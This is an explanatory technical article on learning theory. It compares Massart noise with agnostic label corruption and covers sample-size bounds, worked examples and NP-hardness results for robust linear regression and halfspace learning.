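# Massart noise and agnostic label corruption: how they differ and what an efficient algorithm can learn under each

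## What are Massart noise and agnostic label corruption?

Massart noise and agnostic label corruption are two mathematical models of wrong labels in training data. In both, an adversary may corrupt a limited share of the labels. The adversary chooses which labels to corrupt under agnostic label corruption, but under Massart noise the labels are selected at random and the adversary decides only whether and how to change them. For linear regression, this restriction turns a computationally hard problem into one that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

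The adversary is a device for proofs and doesn't imply that anyone is tampering with the data. A guarantee that holds against every adversary of a given kind also holds for any errors such an adversary could have produced, even if they came from tired annotators or a faulty sensor.

### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives examples, each a pair (x, y) of an input x and a label y, and must produce a rule that predicts the labels of new inputs. Labels are categories in classification and real numbers in regression (Diochnos, 2026, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*). An input here is a list of d numbers, where d is the dimension.

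Three kinds of rule matter most for comparing the noise models. In linear regression, the true label is y = w\*·x, where w\* is an unknown list of d weights and w\*·x is the weighted sum of the input's coordinates. ReLU regression replaces this with y = max(0, w\*·x). The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a standard component of neural networks, and it is awkward because every input with a negative w\*·x gets the same label, zero. A halfspace is a classifier that labels a point +1 or −1 according to which side of a hyperplane it lies on. If the hyperplane passes through the origin, the label is y = sign(w\*·x).

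With clean labels, any d linearly independent inputs give d equations that determine the weights of a linear function, and linear programming finds a halfspace that fits the sample. Wrong labels make both problems harder because the sample does not identify which examples to drop.

An algorithm is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in the dimension, the size of the input (including the number of bits needed to write the examples down) and 1/ε, where ε is the target accuracy. Trying every subset of the labels as the possible set of errors is not efficient, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of labels. A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds whatever distribution the inputs come from. This is a strong requirement, because a single contrived distribution is enough to refute the guarantee. Much of the literature on robust learning instead assumes that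 the inputs are Gaussian or otherwise well spread.

Both terms belong to the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. With probability at least 1 − δ, a PAC learner must output a rule whose error is below ε. The small failure probability δ allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

### Random classification noise

Random classification noise, from a 1988 paper by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, is the mildest of the standard label noise models. Each binary label flips independently with the same probability η < 1/2.

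Suppose a classifier h is wrong about the true label on a share R of the inputs. It disagrees with the label in the data either when h errs and the label is intact, which has probability (1 − η)R, or when h is right and the label has flipped, which has probability η(1 − R). The sum is

η + (1 − 2η)R.

This increases with R, so the noise shrinks the gaps between classifiers' error rates but does not change their order, and the classifier that best fits the noisy distribution is also the best on clean labels. Learning does require more data under noise. For a finite class of H classifiers, Diochnos shows that 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) examples are enough to find a good one by counting disagreements with the labels. At a noise rate of 0.4, the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is 25.

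### Massart noise

Massart noise, also called bounded noise, lets the probability of a flipped label vary from input to input. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) defines it using a true classifier f and, for each input x, a flip probability η(x) that the learner does not know. The label equals f(x) with probability 1 − η(x) and −f(x) with probability η(x). The only constraint is that η(x) ≤ η < 1/2 for every x. Random classification noise is the special case in which η(x) equals η everywhere.

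At no input is this noise heavier than random noise at rate η, so it looks like the easier model. To see why it may not be, repeat the calculation above with a varying rate. The probability that h disagrees with the label in the data is now

E[η(x)] + E[(1 − 2η(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ f(x)}],

where E is the average over inputs and 1{...} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The true classifier f still comes out best, because each weight 1 − 2η(x) is positive. The order of the rest can change. Take one classifier that errs on 20% of the inputs, all of them in a region where η(x) = 0.4, and another that errs on 10%, all in a region without noise. The first picks up only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of extra disagreement and the second picks up 0.10, so the classifier with twice the true error looks better on the data. Algorithms built for a single known flip rate can fail under Massart noise.

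In the other description of the model, an adversary gains control of each label independently with probability η, and may then corrupt it or leave it as it is. *Classification Under Misspecification* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from crowdsourcing, in which an agency hands out labelling work at random and some of the workers are untrustworthy. Those workers can put any label they like on the examples they receive, but they do not choose which ones they receive.

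The two descriptions define the same thing if the adversary is oblivious, meaning that it fixes its policy for each possible input before the sample is drawn. To produce a given flip probability η(x), the adversary flips each label it controls at x with probability η(x)/η. Conversely, any such policy gives a flip probability of at most η at each input.

An adaptive adversary, which sees the entire sample before acting, is stronger. It could corrupt every label it controls if the first input in the sample has a positive first coordinate, and none otherwise. No function η(x) describes the resulting errors, because they depend on one another and flip probabilities produce independent errors. Moitra accordingly marks the random-fraction reading "sort of" in the tutorial slides *Supervised Learning with Massart Noise*.

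The gap is harmless for the main halfspace algorithms. Chen and colleagues define a non-oblivious Massart adversary that sees all the inputs, the true weights and the full list of labels under its control before it chooses any of those labels. Their own algorithms and the 2019 algorithm of Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos keep their guarantees against this adversary, except that error is now measured on the corrupted dataset. These can be interpreted as learning guarantees if the data is split randomly into training and test sets. The proofs require only that the true halfspace scores well on the loss the algorithm minimises. Leaving a controlled label uncorrupted can only improve that score, so the worst case is when the adversary corrupts every label it controls, and those labels are selected at random.

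### Agnostic label corruption

In agnostic label corruption, also called adversarial label noise, the adversary chooses which labels to corrupt. Given 1,000 examples and a noise rate of 0.1, it may corrupt any 100 labels, so it can make every label wrong in a cluster of 100 similar inputs. A Massart adversary at the same rate also controls about 100 labels, but they are randomly scattered through the sample.

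*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) distinguishes two forms of agnostic label corruption, agnostic noise and nasty classification noise. In agnostic noise, the adversary first chooses a labelling function, possibly randomised, that differs from the true classifier with probability at most η, and the examples are then drawn independently. In nasty classification noise, the adversary sees the whole clean sample before changing about an η fraction of its labels. Seeing the sample can only help the adversary, but according to the paper, recent work has shown the two to be equivalent up to polynomial factors in samples and running time. The name "agnostic label corruption" can therefore cover both.

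The word "agnostic" comes from a version of the problem without an adversary. The learner assumes nothing about how the labels arose and tries to do nearly as well as the best classifier in some class. This is equivalent to the model with an adversary, because the labels that the best classifier gets wrong can be treated as the corrupted ones, and the noise rate is then that classifier's error.

### Real-valued labels

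Unlike a binary label, which can be wrong in only one way, a real-valued label can be wrong by any amount, so *ReLU Regression with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Park and Tzamos, 2022) defines the noise by which labels an adversary controls. The inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Each label equals the true value f(x) with probability 1 − η, and with probability η the adversary can set it to any value, including the correct one. The adversary is adaptive, because it chooses these values after seeing the sample and which labels it can corrupt. Under this definition, the uncorrupted examples, called inliers, fit the true function exactly.

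In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) study almost the same regression model under the name Huber contamination of the responses, where "responses" means labels. With probability 1 − η the label is w\*·x + ξ, where ξ is random observation noise with mean zero, and with probability η the adversary supplies it. They describe Massart noise as the classification version of their problem. Their model differs from the 2022 definition in that the uncorrupted labels include the noise ξ, and the inputs can be any fixed list of bounded vectors instead of a random sample. It also differs from Peter Huber's original model from the 1960s, in which the contamination replaces whole data points.

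The noise rate η must be below 1/2 because at η = 1/2 the adversary can make half of the labels follow a false linear function and leave the other half on the true one, and by symmetry no algorithm can tell which is which. An estimator's breakdown point is the noise rate at which its guarantee fails, so no estimator can have a breakdown point above 1/2 under Massart noise.

### What counts as success

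Results in this field aim at four different goals.

The strongest goal for classification is error opt + ε. The error of a classifier h is the probability that h(x) differs from the label y in the data, noise included, and opt is the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves. Under Massart noise, opt is the average of η(x), so it is at most η. By the formula for varying flip rates, a classifier with error opt + ε disagrees with the true one on at most a fraction ε/(1 − 2η) of inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that, for halfspaces, a number of examples polynomial in d and 1/ε contains enough information to reach this goal. That does not guarantee that an efficient algorithm can reach it.

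Error η + ε is a weaker goal than opt + ε, sometimes much weaker. If η(x) is 0.4 on a tenth of the inputs and zero on the rest, then opt is 0.04, but a classifier with error 0.4 meets the η + ε goal. If error is measured against the true classifier's labels instead of the noisy ones, the guarantee becomes 2η + ε.

In regression, one can ask for exact recovery, which means that the algorithm outputs w\* itself. This is reasonable when the inliers satisfy y = w\*·x exactly, because enough correct equations determine the weights. The labels from a halfspace don't determine its weights in this way, because a slightly tilted hyperplane gives the same labels on any finite sample with no point on the boundary.

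Once the inliers carry observation noise, exact recovery is out of reach and the goal becomes a small clean loss, which is prediction error measured against the true values. For an estimate w on n inputs, the clean squared loss is

(1/n) Σ (w·xᵢ − w\*·xᵢ)².

The clean loss does not include the corrupted labels. If the adversary changes one label to a million, the squared error on the observed data becomes huge for every sensible estimate, but the clean loss of a given estimate does not change.

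Error rates under agnostic corruption of binary labels can be measured against either the corrupted labels or the true classifier. A learner with enough data and unlimited computing time can reach an error of about η against the corrupted labels by picking the classifier that fits them best. Blanc reports that no learner restricted to deterministic classifiers can guarantee an error below 2η against the true classifier, and shows that randomised classifiers can get down to η. Under Massart noise, Diochnos defines success by error against the true classifier, whereas the halfspace papers mostly count disagreements with the noisy labels.

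### Where the models came from

According to the 2019 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues, Sloan defined Massart noise in 1988, at the first Conference on Learning Theory, under the name "malicious misclassification noise" and in terms of what an adversary controls. Sloan asked whether an efficient algorithm could learn disjunctions (an OR of several yes-or-no features) under such noise. Vapnik had described a very similar model in 1982, and Rivest and Sloan returned to Sloan's model in 1994. The current name comes from a 2006 paper by Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec on risk bounds in statistical learning. The agnostic model goes back to Haussler in 1992 and to Kearns, Schapire and Sellie in 1994.

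The terminology is still not settled. Diochnos's November 2026 survey lists Massart noise and "malicious classification noise" as separate models, although the 2019 paper treats Sloan's version as equivalent to Massart noise. They differ on whether the adversary is oblivious. In the survey's malicious model the adversary may react to earlier examples, while in its Massart model the flips are independent. Diochnos also reserves the word "noise" for models in which chance decides where corruption can happen, and classes an adversary who selects the examples as a poisoning attack. By that definition, agnostic corruption is not noise when the adversary picks labels from a finished sample.

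### The models in order of the adversary's power

Oblivious noise, a weaker model than Massart noise, is a regression model in which the adversary adds errors to at most an η fraction of the labels without knowing the inputs. Because the errors are independent of the inputs, shuffling them at random changes nothing, so their positions can be treated as random. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this in the 2022 paper to prove that a Massart adversary can imitate an oblivious one. With m examples, the Massart adversary needs a noise rate of η + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. The extra term covers the chance that it controls too few labels. Because the oblivious adversary is weaker, some algorithms can withstand its noise at rates close to 1.

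Models at the other end let the adversary alter inputs as well as labels. Under malicious noise, chance decides when the adversary acts, and the adversary then supplies a whole example. Diochnos presents a proof by Kearns and Li that no algorithm with target error ε can tolerate such noise at a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more. Take two classifiers that agree on a point u and disagree on a point v, and let v have probability ε. Whenever the adversary acts, it returns v with the wrong label. At a noise rate of ε/(1 + ε), v appears equally often with each label whichever classifier is correct, so the learner cannot tell which one is, and a wrong guess gives it error ε. An adversary that can change only the labels of randomly chosen examples cannot do this, because it cannot make v appear more often. Under nasty noise, also called strong contamination, the adversary also chooses which examples to replace.

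The noise models in the table do not form a strict hierarchy. Random classification noise and oblivious noise apply to different tasks. Nasty noise includes agnostic label corruption as a special case, but malicious noise does not, because it corrupts examples at random positions.

| Model | Who decides which examples can be corrupted | What the adversary controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance, with the same probability η for every label | Nothing; every selected label flips |
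| Oblivious noise (regression) | The adversary, without seeing the inputs, so in effect chance | The size of each additive error, chosen without seeing the inputs |
| Massart noise | Chance, with probability at most η < 1/2 for each label | Whether to corrupt a selected label and, in regression, its new value |
| Tsybakov noise | Chance, with flip probabilities that may approach 1/2 | The flip probabilities, provided that few inputs have one close to 1/2 |
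| Agnostic label corruption | The adversary, up to an η fraction of the labels | Both the positions and the new labels |
| Corruption of inputs and labels together | Chance in malicious noise, the adversary in nasty noise | The entire example |

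## What does an adversary lose when it cannot choose which labels to corrupt?

The adversary can no longer concentrate its corruptions. A small group of inputs can hold all the information about some part of the answer, and an adversary that chooses which labels to corrupt can use all its corruptions on that group. When chance picks the labels, the fraction corrupted in that group is only about the same as in the whole sample.

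### One data set under both models

Suppose 100 points lie on a line, 90 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 1. Uncorrupted labels equal w\*x exactly, the slope w\* is either +10 or −10, and the noise rate is 0.1. The points at x = 0 have the true label 0 under either slope, so only the ten points at x = 1 carry information about which slope is correct.

Under agnostic label corruption, the adversary may change any ten labels. If the slope is +10, the adversary changes the ten informative labels from 10 to −10. If the slope is −10, it changes nothing. The learner receives the same 100 examples in both cases, so no algorithm can tell the two slopes apart, however long it runs. A larger sample in the same proportions doesn't help, because the adversary can then change proportionally more labels.

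An estimate w has a clean squared loss of 0.1 × (w − w\*)². The safest guess is w = 0, which has a loss of 10 under either slope, while every other guess has a larger loss under one of them. The loss of 10 equals ηR², where R is the largest size a true prediction can have, here 10. In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, Chen and colleagues use this construction to prove that every algorithm has a clean squared loss of at least order ηR² when the adversary chooses the locations. The adversary needs fewer corruptions than it is allowed, because changing five of the ten informative labels would leave an even split that both slopes fit equally well.

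Under Massart noise at the same rate, the adversary controls each label with probability 0.1. On average it controls one of the ten informative labels, and about 35% of the time it controls none. It needs five to tie a majority vote at x = 1, and the chance that it gets five or more is about 0.16%. If it gets fewer, the vote gives the exact slope. Its other corruptions, about nine on average, fall at x = 0, where every line through the origin predicts zero. More data now helps a lot, because with 1,000 points in the same proportions, the chance that the adversary controls at least half of the 100 informative labels is below 10⁻²².

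The impossibility under free placement depends on the informative inputs being rare. Earlier algorithms that tolerate free placement assume that informative inputs are not rare, as Chen and colleagues point out. One common assumption, hypercontractivity, puts a constant upper bound on the ratio of the inputs' fourth moment to the square of their second moment. For inputs that equal 1 with probability η and 0 otherwise, this ratio is 1/η, so no single constant covers every small η.

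### Three guarantees from random placement

Let g(x) be any non-negative weight that depends only on the input. Because the adversary controls each label with probability at most η, whatever the input,

E[g(x) · 1{the label is corrupted}] ≤ η · E[g(x)].

The corrupted examples therefore carry at most an η share of the total weight, whatever the choice of g. Agnostic corruption guarantees this only when g is constant. In the example, g(x) = x puts all the weight on the ten points at x = 1, and the agnostic adversary corrupts all ten. Algorithms for Massart noise rely on three consequences of the inequality.

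**The correct label is the likely majority at every input**, because each label is correct with probability at least 1 − η, which is more than one half. If labels are real numbers, the correct value is therefore the median of the labels at that input. Diakonikolas and colleagues give this as the intuition for fitting a function by least absolute error, since the median minimises absolute error at a single input. Corruption can move the mean far from the correct value. If the adversary changes one of the ten informative labels from 10 to a million, their mean becomes 100,009, while their median is still 10.

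By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote over k labels at one input with noise rate η fails with probability at most exp(−k(1 − 2η)²/2). To keep the failure probability below 1%, it is enough to have 15 labels at a noise rate of 0.1, or 231 at a rate of 0.4.

Votes of this kind work even in regions that hold almost none of the data. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studies a learner that picks points from an unlabelled pool and asks for their labels. To find the label of a given direction, it collects several pool points close to that direction and takes a majority vote of their labels. It may return many times to a region whose total probability is far below the target error ε. Massart noise has the same bound on the flip probability there as everywhere else, but an agnostic adversary could corrupt the whole region by changing only a tiny fraction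 of all labels. Sharma leaves open whether a comparable result is possible under adversarial noise.

The median is exact only if the inliers have no observation noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the adversary can shift the median by an amount of order ησ, and Chen and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee a clean squared loss below order η²σ². This limit is still much smaller than ηR² when σ is small compared with R. For η = 0.1, σ = 1 and R = 10, the two quantities are 0.01 and 10, ignoring constants.

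**The true function's weighted error stays at most η under every reweighting of the inputs**, because reweighting changes how often each input counts but not the probability that its label is flipped. Moitra, in *Learning with Massart Noise, and Connections to Fairness*, makes the same point about the true halfspace's loss when one restricts the data to part of the domain, and adds that this is "not true in agnostic learning". At x = 1 in the example, the agnostic adversary has made the true function wrong on every label.

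This limit on the adversary lets a learner test its current guess. Under Massart noise, a halfspace with error well above η on some region cannot be the true one. Under agnostic corruption, even the best halfspace overall may do badly on that region, so high error there does not rule a halfspace out. The halfspace algorithm in *Classification Under Misspecification* repeatedly looks for regions where its current halfspace fails. It cannot search every region because, as Chen and colleagues note, a sample may contain no points from a region of very low probability.

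**The inliers keep nearly the same covariance as the whole data set.** Covariance here means the average of (v·x)² in each direction v, without subtracting the mean. With g(x) = (v·x)², the inequality gives the inliers at least a 1 − η share of it in expectation. In their regression paper, Chen and colleagues prove a version for finite samples. If every input has length at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

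(1/n) Σ over inliers (v·xᵢ)² ≥ (1 − η) · (1/n) Σ over all i (v·xᵢ)² − α‖v‖²

holds for all v at once, where α is a small slack below η. The sample size n must be at least of order η ln(min(n, d)/δ)/α². An adversary may even choose the inputs one at a time in response to what has happened so far, provided that chance decides whether each label is corruptible only after its input is fixed.

Setting v = w − w\* shows why this condition helps a regression algorithm. The left side is then the error of w on the inliers, and the sum on the right is its clean loss on all the inputs. An estimate that is accurate on the inliers must therefore be accurate overall, apart from the slack. This can fail when the adversary chooses which labels to corrupt. In the example, the adversary leaves inliers only at x = 0. A slope of −10 fits them perfectly even if the true slope is +10, in which case its clean squared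 loss is 40.

The slack is unavoidable, because random placement protects only information that appears more than once. Suppose that each of n inputs reveals a different coordinate of w\* and nothing about the others. If the adversary controls the only label that reveals a coordinate, the learner cannot find that coordinate. In Chen and colleagues' version of this example, missing a coordinate of size R adds R²/n to the squared loss, which, unlike ηR², shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

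### If the adversary can also change the inputs

These guarantees all require that the adversary cannot change the weights g(x). If it can rewrite the inputs of the examples it controls, choosing those examples at random no longer helps the learner.

In the 100-point example with a true slope of +10, suppose the adversary is randomly given nine examples at x = 0 and one at x = 1. It changes the nine from (0, 0) to (1, −10) and the other from (1, 10) to (0, 0). The learner now sees 82 points at (0, 0), nine at (1, 10) and nine at (1, −10). If the true slope were −10, the mirror image of this attack would produce the same data. Chen and colleagues prove that the clean squared loss is again at least of order ηR² for every algorithm.

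The adversary no longer needs to control the informative examples, because it can turn uninformative examples into informative ones. The Kearns–Li argument against malicious noise uses the same trick for classification. As with free placement, the result requires no assumptions about the inputs. For well-spread inputs, Chen and colleagues cite work in which the learner filters out suspicious inputs, then applies a method that tolerates bad labels.

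### Why nothing works at a noise rate of one half

At η = 1/2, the data can be an equal mixture of a true and a false linear function, with no way to tell which is which. The data may still determine the pair, and then a single label known to be clean would identify the true function, as long as the two functions differ at that input and there is no observation noise. Chen and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that even finding the pair is computationally hard in general.

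The number of labels needed rises steeply before this point. By the Hoeffding bound above, a majority vote with a 1% chance of failure takes about 23,000 labels at a noise rate of 0.49.

Predicting well is easier than identifying the true function. Where the flip probability is exactly 1/2, either label is wrong half the time, so a classifier that disagrees with the true function there has no higher error. A learner can therefore still reach error opt + ε at η = 1/2, but it needs more examples.

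### How many examples a learner needs without computational limits

The two models are easiest to compare for classification when success is measured by excess error, the amount by which a classifier's error on the noisy labels exceeds opt. Under both models, enough data brings the excess error below any ε. We couldn't compare rates using error against the true labels, because under agnostic corruption that error may not approach zero even with unlimited data.

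Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, analyse the learner that picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements with the sample. Let d be the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For halfspaces through the origin, it equals the dimension of the inputs. After n examples, the expected excess error under Massart noise is at most a constant times

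(d / (n(1 − 2η))) · (1 + ln(n(1 − 2η)²/d))

if 1 − 2η is larger than √(d/n), and at most a constant times √(d/n) otherwise. They also prove that no learner can guarantee less than the order of the smaller of √(d/n) and d/(n(1 − 2η)), so the upper bound is optimal up to the logarithm.

Equivalently, reaching excess error ε takes about d/((1 − 2η)ε) examples. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, state the same rate, with logarithmic factors, and contrast it with order d/ε² in the agnostic case. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, Massart noise requires 12,500 examples at η = 0.1 and 50,000 at η = 0.4, compared with 1,000,000 in the agnostic case. The advantage disappears when 1 − 2η falls to about ε, which here happens at η = 0.495.

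Learning under Massart noise takes fewer examples because a nearly optimal classifier must closely match the true one. A classifier with excess error ε can disagree with the true one on at most a fraction ε/(1 − 2η) of the inputs. On the rest, the two make the same mistakes, which cancel when the learner compares their scores. The variance of the comparison is therefore at most ε/(1 − 2η), and detecting a gap of ε takes about 1/((1 − 2η)ε) examples. Under agnostic corruption, two classifiers can disagree on a large share of the inputs and still have error rates only ε apart. The variance then stays large, and detecting the gap takes about 1/ε² examples.

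The figure d/ε² is a worst case over all noise rates, so it overstates the difference at η = 0.1. Massart and Nédélec quote a lower bound from Devroye and Lugosi that corresponds to about opt · d/ε² examples, and observe that the hardest distributions have flip probabilities close to 1/2. An agnostic adversary can create these distributions by concentrating its budget. Suppose a fifth of the data is spread evenly over 100 points that the class can label in every way. If the adversary flips labels there with probability 0.475, it corrupts 9.5% of all labels, which is within its budget. A learner that gets all 100 points wrong has an excess error of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. To tell a flip probability of 0.475 from one of 0.525, the learner needs roughly 400 labels at each point, or 200,000 examples in total. A Massart adversary with η = 0.1 cannot create this difficulty because it cannot raise the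 flip probability above 0.1 at any point.

*Classification Under Misspecification* cites Massart and Nédélec for a sample-size lower bound of order 1/ε² that holds even for random classification noise. Their bound has that form only when 1 − 2η is at most of order ε. At any fixed noise rate below 1/2, the required sample size grows like 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

For halfspaces in two or more dimensions, the logarithm is unavoidable. Massart and Nédélec prove a lower bound that contains it, although with an extra factor of 2η that they could not remove. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) shows that the classes that avoid the logarithm in the dependence on n are exactly those with a finite star number. The star number is the largest number of points for which there is a classifier such that, for each point, another classifier in the class disagrees with it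 at that point and at none of the others. It is infinite for halfspaces in the plane because, however many points are placed on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest.

With a single source of data, Massart noise is statistically hardly worse than random classification noise. Hanashiro and colleagues show that this changes when a learner must do well on k sources that share a true classifier. With clean labels, about (d + k)/ε examples are enough. At a fixed noise rate of 1/4, they prove a lower bound of order d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε), because the learner must in effect verify on every source that its classifier is nearly optimal. For d = k = 100 and ε = 0.01, clean labels require about 20,000 examples, while the lower bound with noise is about a million, which is no better than learning each source separately. If the optimal error of each source is also unknown, as it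 is under Massart noise, the bound gains a further term of order k√d/ε. This term exceeds the number of examples needed for verification only when d is larger than 1/ε².

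## Why is regression computationally hard when corruptions can be placed anywhere?

A learner with unlimited computing time can search for the linear function that agrees exactly with the most labels. Under agnostic label corruption, this search makes regression computationally hard, even when the best function is unique. Other ways of fitting the same corrupted labels are computationally easy.

### Fitting corrupted labels and predicting clean ones

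Least squares picks the weights w that minimise Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² over the observed labels. Setting the derivatives to zero gives d linear equations in d unknowns, which a computer can solve quickly however the adversary corrupts the labels. Matching the lowest squared loss on the observed labels is therefore easy for linear regression, even in the agnostic model, but the resulting weights can predict the clean labels badly.

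In the following example the true weights are (2, 1), and the adversary has added 12 to the last two labels.

| Input | True label | Observed label | Least-squares prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 17 | 14 |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 16 | 13 |

The least-squares weights are (5, 4). Their total squared error on the observed labels is 72, compared with 288 for the true weights. However, their clean squared loss is 36, while the true weights have zero clean loss. Larger corruptions would increase the clean loss of the least-squares weights without limit.

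Choosing the weights that exactly match the most labels recovers the true weights here. The true weights match four of the six labels. Any other weights agree with the true ones on at most one of these inputs, so they match at most three labels, one clean and two corrupted. The weights (6, 5) match three.

Each example is an equation w·x = y in the unknown weights w, so the task is to find weights that satisfy as many equations as possible in a system with no exact solution. This problem is called the maximum feasible subsystem problem, Max-Satisfy, or ℓ0-minimisation, the last because the "ℓ0 norm" of a list of errors is the number of nonzero errors.

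No other function fits the labels as well as the true one if every hyperplane through the origin contains less than a 1 − 2η share of the inputs. Another function can agree with the true one only on such a hyperplane, so elsewhere it can match only corrupted labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues give a weaker condition in the 2022 paper, that the sample is large enough and spans all d dimensions. The two-slope example shows that this condition is not enough when the adversary chooses where to place the corruptions.

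With two weights, a learner can solve every pair of equations and count how many examples fit each solution. With d weights, it would have to try subsets of d equations, and d randomly chosen examples are all clean with probability about (1 − η)^d. At η = 0.1, this is 12% for d = 20 and about 10⁻²³ for d = 500.

### Why counting agreements is hard

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Such an algorithm would mean P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

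A short reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, shows that ℓ0-minimisation is NP-hard. The question in 3-SAT is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true, where a clause has a form such as "a or b or not c". Write true as 1 and false as 0, and turn this clause into the equation

a + b + (1 − c) = 1 + s + 2t,

where s and t are new unknowns used only for this clause. If all the unknowns are 0 or 1, a true clause allows exactly one choice of s and t, and a false clause allows none. Now add the two equations v = 0 and v = 1 for every unknown v, including the new ones. At most one equation in each pair can hold, so with N unknowns every assignment violates at least N equations. It violates exactly N only if every unknown is 0 or 1 and every clause equation holds. An algorithm that minimises the number of violated equations would therefore solve 3-SAT.

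The best assignments correspond one to one with the solutions of the 3-SAT formula. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that satisfiability remains hard, under randomised reductions, for formulas with at most one solution. ℓ0-minimisation is therefore hard even when the best weights are unique.

This reduction does not rule out an algorithm that comes close to the best answer. *The Hardness of Approximate Optima in Lattices, Codes, and Systems* (Arora, Babai and colleagues, 1997) shows that approximation is hard too. As Fan states its theorems in *The Approximation Complexity of Euclidean Metric Repair* (2026), it is NP-hard to approximate the minimum number of violated rational equations within any constant factor. If a polynomial-time algorithm achieved a factor of 2^((log N)^(1−β)) for some fixed β between 0 and 1, where N is now the number of bits needed to write the system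 down, then every problem in NP would have a quasipolynomial-time algorithm. Quasipolynomial time is 2 raised to a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size, slightly more than polynomial.

Even if the minimum number of violated equations is hard to approximate, an efficient algorithm could still find useful weights. If the best weights violate 1% of the equations, weights that violate ten times as many still satisfy 90%. Feige and Reichman (2006), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Max-Satisfy*, instead study the maximum number of equations that can be satisfied. They prove that, for n equations, no efficient algorithm gets within a factor of n^(1−ε) of this maximum unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time. But even the best assignment violates many equations in the hard systems, so the theorem does not cover regression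 at a low noise rate.

Two independent papers closed this gap in 2006. One of them, *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* by Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, shows that it is hard to find an assignment satisfying an ε share of the equations, even if some assignment satisfies a 1 − ε share. It then extends this hardness result to halfspaces.

The equations in the 2006 papers can contain many unknowns. In *Hardness of Solving Sparse Overdetermined Linear Systems*, Guruswami and Raghavendra prove the same kind of result with three unknowns per equation. For all constants ε, δ > 0, given a system of equations of the form xᵢ + xⱼ = xₖ + c with integer c, it is NP-hard to distinguish two cases:

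- some integer assignment satisfies at least a 1 − ε share of the equations;
- no assignment, even of real numbers, satisfies more than a δ share.

In regression terms, the unknowns are the weights and c is the label. Each input has two entries equal to 1, one equal to −1 and zeros elsewhere. With ε = δ = 0.01, even when some choice of weights matches 99% of the labels, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find weights that match more than 1%, unless P = NP.

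The problem remains hard even if we accept approximate matches. Guruswami and Raghavendra extend the hardness result from integers to real numbers by randomly rounding each unknown up or down, and show that a satisfied equation still holds after rounding with probability at least 1/8. The same argument works for equations that hold only to within an error smaller than 1.

The theorem therefore also limits how well efficiently computed weights can predict clean labels. Two sets of weights that each match 99% of the observed labels agree on at least 98% of the inputs, so a search with unlimited computation can find weights that predict at least 98% of the clean labels exactly. Unless P = NP, an efficient algorithm cannot guarantee weights whose predictions are within 1 of the clean labels on more than 2% of the inputs. This limit applies only to algorithms that output weights, since a lookup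 table that repeats the observed labels gives the clean label on 99% of the listed inputs, although it does not identify the linear function.

### How the reduction creates a gap

The proof starts from Label Cover, a problem about colouring a network. The nodes form two groups, and each node gets one of R colours. Each connection between a node u in one group and a node v in the other has a rule π that requires u to have colour π(b) if v has colour b. For some fixed γ > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which some colouring obeys every rule from networks in which no colouring obeys more than a 1/R^γ fraction of the rules.

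Guruswami and Raghavendra give every node a table of unknowns, with one unknown for each list of R integers in some finite range. If a node has colour i, its unknown for the list x should equal the i-th entry of x. For a connection between u and v, the reduction draws two random lists x and y and forms a third list y′ by adding x_π(j) to each entry yⱼ. Let A be the table of u and B the table of v. If v has colour b and u has colour π(b), then A(x) = x_π(b), B(y) = y_b and B(y′) = y_b + x_π(b), so

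A(x) + B(y) = B(y′).

This is an equation in three unknowns, and it tests whether the colours obey the rule.

Setting every unknown to zero would otherwise satisfy all these equations, so the reduction forces a table's value to rise by 1 whenever every entry of the list rises by 1. Building this rule into the equations produces the constants c. The reduction also makes small random changes to y′, because otherwise a table that contains the average of each list's entries could pass the test without encoding any single colour. These changes make even a perfect colouring fail a small share of the equations, which is why the theorem has 1 − ε instead of 1.

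For the other direction, suppose some assignment satisfies more than a δ share of the equations. We can use Fourier analysis to extract a short list of candidate colours from each table, and a colouring chosen at random from these lists obeys a constant share of the rules. If R is large enough, this is impossible in a network where every colouring obeys at most a 1/R^γ share.

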